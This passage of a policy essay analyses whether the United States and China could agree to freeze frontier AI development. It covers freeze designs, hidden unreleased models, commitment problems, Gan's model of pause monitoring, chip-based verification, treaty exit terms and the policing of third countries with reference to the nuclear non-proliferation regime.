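McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the White House under President Biden, says that Beijing resists limits because it thinks it can close the gap. He favors keeping China behind, so he is not a neutral source, but China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip fits his reading. Washington approved exports, yet in April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had not sold any to China because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. A government afraid of losing the race within two years would probably have taken the chips. Beijing gave up computing power in the short run to protect its own chip industry, which makes sense if it expects that industry to succeed, but also if it simply fears that Washington will cut off the supply again.

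Until Kimi K3 appeared, American policymakers also took comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Optimism on both sides makes a deal harder. Suppose Beijing sees a 90% chance that the gap will narrow to four months. It then expects a lag of 5.4 months without a deal, so a freeze at eight months would leave it 2.6 months further behind than it expects to be. Suppose Washington sees only a 30% chance of the same narrowing. It expects a lead of 13.8 months, so the freeze would leave its lead 5.8 months shorter than it expects. They can't both be right, but both would see the freeze as a loss of position. If they agreed on the odds, one side's expected loss would equal the other's gain. The losing side would still have to value the safety a freeze provides more than the position it gave up.

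The two governments also disagree about what the race is. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet that the most capable models will bring lasting strategic advantage, and the Chinese strategy as a bet on using good enough AI throughout the economy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes a similar distinction in *Two Loops* (2026). If both bets are sincere, a freeze on capability would stop the competition over the best models, which the United States is trying to win, but not the competition over adoption, which China is trying to win. However, China has not given up on frontier models. Its 2017 plan set the goal of becoming the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, and a freeze that began while China was behind would make it much harder to claim that it had met that goal.

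### Four designs

The word "freeze" covers arrangements with very different effects on the two countries. Four simple versions show the range.

| Design | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops where they are | Further progress | Further progress, including the chance to catch up | Models, chips, research knowledge, revenue |
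| Common ceiling at the American level | Further progress and, in time, its lead in models | Progress beyond the American level | Models until China arrives; chips, research knowledge, revenue |
| Common ceiling below both | New models as good as its present ones | New models as good as its present ones | Existing models, if both may keep them; chips, research knowledge, revenue |
| Cap on chips or compute | Growth in its chip stock, or part of the stock itself | Growth beyond the cap | Existing models, research knowledge, revenue; chips, if the cap follows present stocks |

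If everyone stops where they are, a freeze would indeed lock in the American lead in models. American companies could keep selling the better product while the freeze lasted and spend the income on chips and staff to prepare for its end. China would benefit only because the gap would not widen and the United States would not build anything more dangerous.

A ceiling at the American level has nearly the opposite effect. The United States stops, and China keeps developing until it catches up. How long that would take depends on how fast a trailing country can repeat what the leader has already done, which the next section discusses. Even then, the United States would still have several times as many chips, so it could run many more copies of an equally good model.

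Someone would also have to decide when China had reached the ceiling. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI, using tests it had chosen in advance, found a gap of eight months. Chinese developers now have commercial reasons to advertise how close they are, but under a ceiling they would want low scores so that they could keep training. American officials would have an equal interest in finding that China had already reached the ceiling. The two countries would need to agree on the tests in advance and keep the questions secret from developers on both sides.

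The MIRI draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a ceiling below what both countries have already reached. It looks the most equal of the proposals because neither country could exceed that limit. But existing models would stay in use, so the United States would keep the lead those models give it.

A rough calculation shows how long that could last. Grok 4 took about 500 times the permitted compute, and Qwen3-Max about 15 times. At the threefold yearly saving in compute that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the ceiling would match Qwen3-Max after two and a half years and Grok 4 after a little under six. From then on, the older American model would give its owner no special advantage. But the draft's ban on research would hold back those savings and so make the American advantage last longer. (Compute is only a loose guide to quality, so the real periods could be quite different.)

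Negotiators could remove this inequality by making both countries withdraw every model above the ceiling. American companies would probably lose more, because a company can switch off a model that customers reach only through its servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Copies of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models are on computers around the world, and their users could keep running them.

A cap on compute could hold each country to its present stock of chips or give both the same total. The first would preserve a ratio of about five to one in America's favor, going by the 2025 survey of AI supercomputers. The second would require the United States to shut down much of its hardware or wait while China built up to the limit. Under either cap, developers could still improve their methods, so capability would keep rising. That might suit Chinese companies, which have had to economize for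 years. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks.

China has already faced a compute limit that applied only to it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025) calls the Biden administration's policy of restricting the level of chips China could buy "freeze-in-place". The Trump administration argued that a fixed limit would stop working once Huawei could make chips at that level, and would also give Huawei the Chinese market. Import limits do little to restrict China's own chip production. Beijing would probably see a treaty cap as a continuation of that policy unless the cap clearly restricted American chips too.

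None of these four designs limits how widely a country uses the AI it already has, and China might do well in that area. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over thirty days on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, and that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third. One platform is weak evidence about the whole market, and cheap models bring in less revenue per use. Still, a freeze would give Chinese companies time to win customers with models that were good enough, without a stronger American model arriving every few months.

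### Models that China cannot see

Each design also assumes that both sides know how advanced American AI is, but China does not. The usual estimates of the gap compare released models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician had just used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, so Beijing has public evidence that the unreleased models are strong but can't tell how strong.

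Unreleased models could make the American lead much larger than the gap between public models. Suppose the best American model in private use is five months ahead of the best public one, while Chinese companies, which release much of their work openly, are holding back only one month of progress. The real gap is then twelve months, rather than the eight between public models. A cautious Chinese planner who could not rule out that the Americans were holding back ten months of progress would have to plan for a gap of seventeen.

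Some employees and outside researchers are debating whether companies should stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If that happened, Chinese developers could match the best public American models in well under a year, while their gap with the best internal American models stayed the same or grew. Newspapers would report that China had caught up, and China's leaders would find it harder than ever to tell whether this was true.

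Hidden models also complicate some freeze designs. If everyone had to stop where they are, China would be accepting a gap of unknown size. A ceiling at the American level would have to be based on either America's best public models or its best private ones. If it were based on the private ones, American companies would have to show Chinese testers their strongest systems, including how well those systems hack. If it were based on the public ones, the companies would have to retire their stronger models, but someone could still copy a retired model's files onto a few drives. Chip monitoring under a treaty would reveal future training runs but not those already finished.

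Inspectors could limit what the United States did with a secret model, because running a frontier model for thousands of researchers or a large hacking campaign takes many chips, and the MIRI draft would put all large clusters under inspection. But they would have to tell an undeclared model from a declared one on the same hardware. China would have good reason to ask for a full list of American models before it signed, a request the companies would have strong commercial reasons to resist.

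### The opposite fear in Washington

Many Americans worry that they would lose their lead in a pause. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a petition in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help slow the industry, and reports that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. The worry would be justified if only the United States stopped. A joint freeze that capped models at the American level would also allow China to catch up, but Washington would be deliberately giving up its lead in exchange for a halt to more dangerous models.

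If both countries stopped where they were, the American lead should in principle survive, but it could still erode. Chinese companies could go on studying the American models on sale, and McGuire accuses China of already smuggling chips and illicitly copying models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification itself could expose sensitive information. Because the frontier would no longer be advancing, any secret that reached China would stay valuable for years, whereas today it might be out of date within months.

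Chips could matter more than secrets in the long run. A freeze that covered models but not chip production would give Huawei and SMIC years to expand from a very low base. American suppliers would grow too, but if Chinese output rose from 2% of the American level to 20%, one of China's main handicaps would be much smaller when the race resumed. Such a freeze could keep China behind in models while it lasted and leave the United States facing a much stronger competitor when it ended, confirming both countries' fears.

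## Commitment problems when power is shifting

A freeze could fail even if neither government cared about relative gains. The two could agree on a split that both considered fair, but one could grow stronger during the freeze and then demand better terms. A government that expected this might refuse to sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which means that one side can't credibly promise to honor later a deal that both would like now. The promise is hard to believe because power is shifting, meaning that what each side could obtain by breaking the deal changes over time.

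### Why a fair deal can break down

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys lives and resources, so some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. He found two main reasons why they might not reach it. Governments hide their strength and bluff, so each can misjudge what the other will accept. Even when both can see a good settlement, they may be unable to trust each other to keep it.

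Lack of trust is a serious problem when one state is rising. The declining state can attack now, while its chances are good, or accept a settlement. The rising state wants to avoid a war now, so it would willingly promise to make no new demands. But nobody can enforce that promise, and the rising state will gain by breaking it once it is stronger. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. It also does not have to suspect its rival of hidden ambitions, since the rival's growing power creates the temptation to break the promise.

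Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But the promise would have been worthless, because Austria-Hungary would have had to give way once Russia was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made Germany's leaders more willing to risk a world war.

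*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Two states divide a stream of benefits each year. Either can stop bargaining and fight, which gives it a chance of winning the whole stream but destroys part of it. To prevent a fight, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could expect from fighting now. It can hand over all of this year's benefits, but for later years it can credibly promise only what remains after it takes the share it could by then win by force. If this year's benefits and those later promises are together worth less than the rival expects from fighting now, the rival fights.

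The deal therefore breaks when one side's power grows, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus that peace saves. In the simplest case the states are patient, fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ. The deal breaks when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

The same reasoning applies to a freeze, with an AI race in place of the war. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to the two countries together and a race would destroy 20 of that. The United States has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80, so racing is worth 56 a year to it and 24 to China. An even split of the 20 that a freeze saves would give the United States 66 and China 34, which both prefer to racing.

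If Chinese chip factories expand during the first year of the freeze and raise China's chance of winning a race from 30% to 40%, China could get 32 a year by racing. That leaves up to 68 for the United States, more than the 56 it would get by racing at once, so the freeze can survive. If China's chance rises to 60% instead, China could get 48, which leaves at most 52, and the United States would do better to race at once. This happens whenever China's chance rises by more than 25 percentage points, because the amount China could get by racing then grows by more than the 20 that the freeze saves. In these examples k is zero, so neither government is comparing its gains with the other's.

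China could try to compensate the United States in advance. If Washington got all 100 in the first year, it would have 44 more than it would get by racing. That would cover a shortfall of 4 a year for eleven more years, but not for the decades MIRI has in mind.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If China's chance rose by the same 30 points over ten years, each year's growth in its power would be worth only 2.4, far below the saving of 20. The governments could then revise the terms every year without either one ever gaining by breaking the deal. A freeze with frequent reviews should therefore be safer than one with fixed terms, as long as neither side can jump ahead between reviews.

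The commitment problem also depends on how destructive a race would be. If both governments thought a race would destroy half the benefits, no shift in power could satisfy the inequality, because Δ would have to exceed 1. A shared belief that AI is very dangerous therefore eases the commitment problem as well as the relative-gains problem.

### What each country fears

China would mainly fear that the United States would resume AI development while still ahead. An American president could promise to stay within the freeze until both countries agreed to end it, but could not bind the next president. China has some reason to worry. In 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow to limit missile defenses. It has also withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and then moved to withdraw again.

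A restart alone would not necessarily leave China worse off than refusing the freeze, since the United States is already racing. Signing would leave China worse off if it gave up more progress than the Americans during the pause, or if they restarted before it was ready. American companies could also have entrenched themselves by then. The United States might still lead by eight months when the race resumed, but with much more compute. Plan A's provision for destroying new data centers if the deal collapses partly addresses this risk.

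The fear is greater for anyone who expects a restart to produce superintelligence quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. With that advantage, it could break its earlier promises without other countries being able to punish it, which would be an extreme case of the sudden shift in power that Powell's condition describes. This estimate is only the writer's judgment, but a government that shared it would put little trust in promises about what would happen after a restart.

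The United States has the opposite fear. As Chinese chip production and algorithms improved during the freeze, China would need less and less time to overtake the American models if it broke the deal.

The freeze designs described earlier affect these fears differently. Stopping everyone at their current level while leaving chip production unrestricted would worsen both fears, because China could break out faster each year and the United States could restart with the same lead and more hardware. A ceiling at the American level would mainly worsen the American fear, because China would no longer trail in models once it reached the ceiling. It would reassure China except about the larger American stock of chips. A ceiling below both countries' current levels, with existing models still in use, would mainly worsen the Chinese fear, because an American breakout could start from models that Chinese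 developers were forbidden to match, including some that no American company had released.

A cap on compute reduces the American worry about Chinese factories but not the worry about algorithms. If the cap held each country to its present stock, China could not reduce the American lead in chips during the freeze. Giving both countries the same total would ease China's fear but increase Washington's.

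### Gan's model of a pause

Gan's model, published in November 2026, quantifies the American fear. The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the follower is six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap. At first it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it covers the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. Its catch-up time, the time it needs to reach the leader's halted position, is therefore 12 months for a six-month lag.

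In a simpler version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. If u is close to zero, catching up takes about as long as the original lag. If u is 3.9, it takes twice as long. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and then worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent, so the doubling is not a measurement of China's progress.

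Gan then lets compute grow while both countries pause, assuming that it doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. The gap between their models stays the same. But a follower that began cheating after a year would have twice its original research capacity and would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it began after two years, it would need only 5.7 months.

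The leader's response window, the time it has to act after the follower secretly resumes development, shrinks at the same rate. This window equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Inspectors who could detect cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later, the follower would already have passed the leader by the time they reported the cheating. Gan notes that the visible gap is therefore a poor guide to how much time a country has to respond.

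The next question in the model is whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the deal and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes racing and both get 1.0. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating worse on average than keeping the deal, even though 68% of attempts would succeed.

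A 32% chance of detecting a violation within the window requires little monitoring at first. When the window is 12 months, monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to discover a violation is enough. But halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating rather than racing, so it will spend at most that much on monitoring. In Gan's main example, the cost reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, both governments would rather race than pay for enough inspectors.

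Changing the assumptions moves the date a long way:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None (main example) | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of the control from a race | 2.9 |
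| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes keeping the deal more valuable. Gan assumes it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. In the example of a 36-month pause with monitoring at half the cost, cooperation doesn't actually fail at month 31.8, because by then the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. The pause in Plan A, however, would last five years.

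### How far to trust the dates

All these dates come from assumed values in an invented scenario. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values the model assigns to survival and strategic control, which determine most of the payoffs. The model is more reliable for the direction of each change's effect than for how long a real pause would last.

Whether the deal is supportable depends heavily on the assumed level of danger. The main example uses a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race. In the scenario on which Gan bases the model, the chance is about 80%. At that level, the leader would rather remain paused than answer cheating with another race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, when a race would be safe enough, and cooperation is supportable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version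 of the scenario, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the deal stops being supportable almost immediately because there is too little to gain from it.

The definition of a successful breakout also makes the Chinese threat look larger than it might be. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the beginning can overtake the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, perhaps for a large cyberattack. An American government that cared mainly about who finished first would have less reason to fear Chinese cheating than the 18.9-month figure suggests.

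The model covers China's fear of an American breakout in less detail. Gan simply assumes that China would have 12 months to respond to one. If that window also shrank as compute grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress gave the United States a decisive lead, the last supportable date would fall to month 12.4. Chinese planners would probably consider 12 months generous, because American companies have much more compute and outsiders know little about their unreleased models.

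The payoffs also hold strategic shares constant, which matters more for the question of lock-in. Each country expects half the control over the future in a race and keeps half if both cooperate, so a freeze can't fix China in second place. This assumption leaves out much of the relative-gains worry. When the leader's share is 60% whether the countries race or cooperate, China gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so the last supportable date falls to month 2.9.

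Adding Grieco's k to the model makes cooperation even harder. A successful cheater gets 3.2 and its rival 0.6. At k = 1, the cheater's payoff rises by the gap of 2.6 to 5.8, while the payoffs from cooperating and racing stay the same because both countries get equal amounts. Deterring a cheater would then take a 69% chance of timely discovery instead of 32%. At Gan's main monitoring cost, any k above about 0.28 would prevent the deal from starting. At half that cost, a deal with k = 1 could start but would last only about five months.

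In Gan's model, the fairest freeze, which would let China catch up to the American level, would also be the hardest to keep. Once the two countries were equal, any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead, so cooperation could survive only if a lead had to be long to do real damage. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, Gan finds no supportable deal between equals. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the deal lasts until month 12.4, and if the cheater has to complete all 18 months of development, it lasts until month 22.8. Letting China catch up would address its fear of permanent inferiority but leave both governments less time to react to cheating.

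Growing compute shortens the catch-up time, and Plan A's joint control over new chips could slow that process considerably. But better algorithms can have the same effect as more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold each year, which is not much more than the threefold yearly saving from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite. If algorithmic progress continued in secret, a complete halt to chip production would slow the loss of response time by only about a fifth.

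In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list algorithmic progress and distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. In distributed training, many smaller data centers work together on one model, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. Gan counts the resources that monitoring would consume but not the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into those sites. That risk could make either government less willing to pay for monitoring.

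### What the first defector gains

Another way to keep a deal stable is to reduce what a country gains by breaking it first. In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) considered AI chips with an attached tamper-resistant processor that could report what the chip had been doing or block forbidden work. They compared agreements that rely on reporting with ones that rely on blocking.

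Under a verification-based agreement, the chips provide evidence that each country is following the rules but don't enforce them, so a country that catches the other cheating can start racing at once. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden training runs, and changing the rules requires the agreement of all or most of the major powers. If China secretly found a way around these restrictions, it could use its chips freely while American chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably give the first defector less of an advantage than a ruleset would.

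Their simple model gives each side a value of 1 for keeping the agreement, U for winning a race, and 0 for losing it or suffering a catastrophe. If D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and P is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when:

U × (1 − D) × P < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a country should cheat only if it thinks P is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. With winning still worth 2, a 33% chance of catastrophe would raise the threshold to about 75%.

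The same inequality can show whether a country would sign. Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and values winning at 1.5. It should sign only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trailing state could offer concessions to a leading state that is reluctant to join.

China would seem much easier to persuade. With a 35% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe, it should accept any freeze worth more than 0.47 to it, less than half the value of an equal agreement. But this assumes that losing to the United States would be no better for China than human extinction, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.5 to China, the freeze would have to be worth about 0.77, and a freeze that kept China permanently behind might be worth less than that.

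Verification also has a serious weakness, because it would leave both countries with large stocks of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately try everything the rules had forbidden. Locks would prevent such a sudden race. They would also be safer if a few hours of cheating could be enough to win, though Aarne and Petrie did not think that plausible in 2025. The better design depends on whether governments worry more about one side secretly breaking the locks or about both sides suddenly abandoning the agreement.

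Locks could also give China a stronger guarantee than an American promise. Each side could hold the power to disable much of the other's AI computing by refusing to renew its operating licenses. If Washington restarted AI development against China's wishes, Beijing could switch off many American chips. But either country could also use the veto to extract concessions, and China might find a way to protect its own chips before using the veto. Aarne and Petrie expect trailing states to seek such guarantees early, while they still have enough power to bargain for them, and leading states to prefer something weaker, such as a promise not to develop weapons that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.

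This fits Fearon's argument that a rising state can benefit from limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to its rival. European powers did something similar when they gained territory and let others make compensating gains. But a transfer can also create a new commitment problem if it makes the receiver much stronger. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939 partly because its leaders thought he would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union attacked. Washington could worry about giving China chips as a side payment for the same reason.

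### How a freeze ends

A restart is likely to be the largest shift in power that a freeze produces, so its terms affect whether either country will sign. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, under which the limit on training compute rises, from termination conditions, under which the agreement ends. He favors raising the limit in steps. Powell's condition supports this approach, since several small shifts are easier to bargain over than one large one.

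Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set specific criteria for deciding when its purpose had been achieved and everyone could stop complying, though most explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

His own proposed freeze would last five years. During that time, a new organization would write the conditions for resuming AI development, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. All members would have to agree to those conditions. If they didn't, they could extend the freeze for two years or let it end.

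A great deal depends on whether the freeze ends or continues when its members disagree. If it ends, the United States can resume development with a lead, so China has to bargain in year five under the threat of losing the deal. If it continues until all members agree to end it, a United States content with its lead can keep China behind indefinitely. China might still prefer to continue if its chip production were growing quickly, and then Washington would want to get out. Neither rule is neutral, and the governments would have to choose one before they knew which side it would favor.

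The standard for relaxing the limit raises a similar difficulty. Finke judges that progress in safety research and other preparations would be the most accurate measure of the remaining danger, but that a fixed date would be easier to verify. He argues that a larger lead leaves more room to put accuracy first. China would have good reason to prefer a date, because if the conditions were vague, American officials could keep finding that AI was still too dangerous while China remained behind.

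But a fixed date would give companies time to prepare for the restart. Finke warns that the agreement might have to limit those preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. An approaching end date has one advantage in Gan's model, because late in the pause a cheater no longer has time to overtake a halted leader before the leader resumes on schedule. Legal stockpiling could still continue, and would probably favor the United States because its companies can buy more and better chips.

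Finke argues that governments are more likely to violate a treaty if they have no plausible way to withdraw from it. Open withdrawal is also less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other members know about it and can use the notice period to prepare their response.

The usual withdrawal clause lets a state leave a treaty when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the state normally judges for itself whether they do. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush said the country needed defenses against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, none of which had signed the treaty. Finke likewise includes a withdrawal clause because outsiders might catch up, and would omit it if none could.

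## What policing third parties adds to restraining oneself

If the two leaders halt AI development, outsiders could catch up, so a long freeze needs someone to stop them. If China policed outsiders as well as halting its own development, the deal could become either worse or better for China.

Under Grieco's formula, China's utility from a freeze depends on how the burden of policing is divided. In the earlier example, a freeze worth 6 to China and 10 to the United States had a utility of 2 for China at k = 1. If policing lowers only China's gain, from 6 to 5, the gap widens to 5 and China's utility drops to zero. If it lowers each country's gain by 1, the gap stays at 4 and China's utility drops only to 1.

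### What enforcement would cost China

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Few of these countries could train a frontier model soon, so Beijing would rarely have to threaten one. But Beijing has promised to help their governments, and it would have to tell them that it and Washington had limited what they could build.

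China's record on nuclear sanctions gives some idea of how it would enforce a freeze on others. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from January 2026, credits Beijing with critical help in past efforts to restrain North Korea, although China resisted pressure that might bring down the government there and send refugees across the border. Since 2018, China has called for sanctions relief and hindered new United Nations measures. It has also blocked American attempts to impose further embargoes on Iran, one of its largest oil suppliers. Denying AI chips to a partner would probably not topple its government, so China would have one less reason for leniency, but it would still want to protect the relationship.

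Enforcement would also make China a visible defender of an order that many countries regard as American. The Quincy Institute notes that Russia and China present their resistance to tighter nuclear controls as support for national sovereignty against the West. Beijing would struggle to make that argument about AI while its inspectors worked beside American ones in Brazil or Indonesia. Military action would embarrass it even more. American aircraft struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and under the MIRI draft China could end up reviewing a similar strike on a data center.

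### The conflict with open-weight models

The main commercial cost would fall on Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) explains that nearly all Chinese models are open, and that their developers have used this openness to embed them in technology at home and abroad. But a published model gives every outsider a starting point that would otherwise take thousands of chips to reach. Sixteen H100s could train a downloaded model for another 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. The MIRI draft forbids members to exceed that amount, but a non-member with a few hidden servers could continue training.

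China might therefore have to stop its companies from publishing models above some level of capability. This would hurt them more than it would hurt their American rivals, whose best models are already closed. The Chinese companies could sell access through their own servers instead, but they would need many more chips, because customers who download a model supply their own hardware.

A milder rule could require developers to test a model for dangerous skills, such as hacking, before publishing it. But users can modify a downloaded model without its developer's knowledge, which makes safeguards hard to maintain. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem.

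They also warn that China would see American pressure on its open models as a backdoor attempt to make the country less competitive. That suspicion would be understandable, because the United States does not restrict its own open models and its 2025 AI Action Plan praised their "geostrategic value". Applying one rule to both countries would remove the double standard, but Chinese companies would still lose more.

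A ceiling at the American level would delay this conflict, because Chinese developers could publish their models while they were well below it. Once the models came close to the ceiling, third parties could build on each new release to pass it, so China would have to restrict publication just when its companies had their best products to offer.

### What China would gain

Third parties are closer to overtaking China than to overtaking the United States. Suppose the next contender needs 24 months to reach the American frontier, in line with MIRI's estimate, and China halts eight months behind the United States. The contender would then pass China after 16 months, eight months before it passed the United States. Under a ceiling that let China catch up, the contender would pass both at about the same time.

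Many of the most likely contenders are American partners. France, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have some combination of money, researchers and access to advanced chips. A Japanese model that surpassed China's would worry Beijing much more than it would worry Washington. American companies could also get around the freeze if their researchers moved to third countries and continued their work there. China would therefore have good reason to want enforcement, provided that Washington restrained its own partners as well as China's.

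An enforcer also helps write the rules. Under the MIRI draft, China would have a veto on the council and a say over training runs in other member countries. This would give Beijing authority over French or Japanese AI that it could not get by building better models.

These gains could outweigh the burden of policing. Suppose policing third parties is worth 3 to China and 2 to the United States, and the burden is 1 for each. The whole deal is then worth 8 to China and 11 to the United States. At k = 1, China's utility rises from 2 to 5. The numbers are invented, but they show that adding a duty could make a freeze more acceptable to the trailing power.

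### Why two rivals policed the bomb together

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which they opened for signature in 1968, recognizes five nuclear powers. Every other member agrees not to acquire the bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament.

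Scholars have usually explained this arrangement either as a grand bargain that most states accepted because they preferred it to a world full of nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak. Coe and Vaynman (2015) combined the two views in a game-theoretic model. They argue that some states would have built the bomb whatever the treaty offered, so the superpowers had to coerce them. But coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers had enough only because most states complied willingly.

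In an invented example, each superpower gains 10 from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and loses 2 for each state it forces to comply. A superpower acting alone could coerce up to five states before its losses exceeded its gain. Two that split the losses equally could coerce up to ten. Even together, they would lose far more than they gained by coercing a hundred, so the treaty had to be attractive enough to keep the number of holdouts small.

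Willing compliance also depended on coercing others. In his review of the article for Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Hal Brands stresses that states were readier to give up the bomb if they expected the great powers to stop their neighbors from getting it. Otherwise, restraint would have left them weaker than their peers. If the superpowers had let a few holdouts succeed, other states could have changed their minds, and enforcement would have become harder.

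The superpowers worked together both to share the burden of enforcement and to keep from being exploited by each other. If Washington had punished an ally for seeking the bomb while Moscow offered that ally help, Washington could have lost the ally without stopping the weapon. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense.

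They attribute the timing to trouble within each alliance. They argue that the superpowers could have promoted such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. France and China then became more defiant as they acquired the bomb. Both superpowers concluded that a nuclear ally was harder to control, and became more willing to devote resources to enforcement.

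Coe and Vaynman documented how the superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the treaty, and assembled a data set of how they reacted when states failed to join or comply. As Coe and Vaynman predicted, the two governments responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed other states to accept the treaty, and did not help or reassure those seeking the bomb. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. The reactions are good evidence that the superpowers colluded. The conclusion about proliferation is less certain, because it relies on the model to estimate what states would have done without the regime.

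China has considerable bargaining power over AI enforcement because it could exploit American restrictions. If the United States cut off chips to a Gulf state that was building a frontier model, and Huawei supplied them instead, the United States would lose a customer and the model would still get built. China has few chips to spare now, so the threat is small, but it would grow with Chinese production. China's most valuable contribution to enforcement could be refusing to sell chips to such states.

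The condition that most states comply willingly looks easy to meet while few countries can train a frontier model. It would become harder to meet as better methods reduced the compute needed, because many more governments and companies could then afford to train one, and the two enforcers would have to persuade or coerce them all.

### Threats and bribes

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models what such enforcers should offer. Each potential nuclear state has a local rival. The bomb costs c to build, and z measures the intensity of the rivalry. A state that arms alone gets z − c, and its unarmed rival gets −z. If both arm, each gets −c, and if neither does, each gets 0. If z exceeds c, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both arm.

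The enforcers can change this choice by paying a state to join the treaty and threatening a sanction d if it stays out. The payment a has to cover whatever temptation the threat leaves:

a = z − c − d

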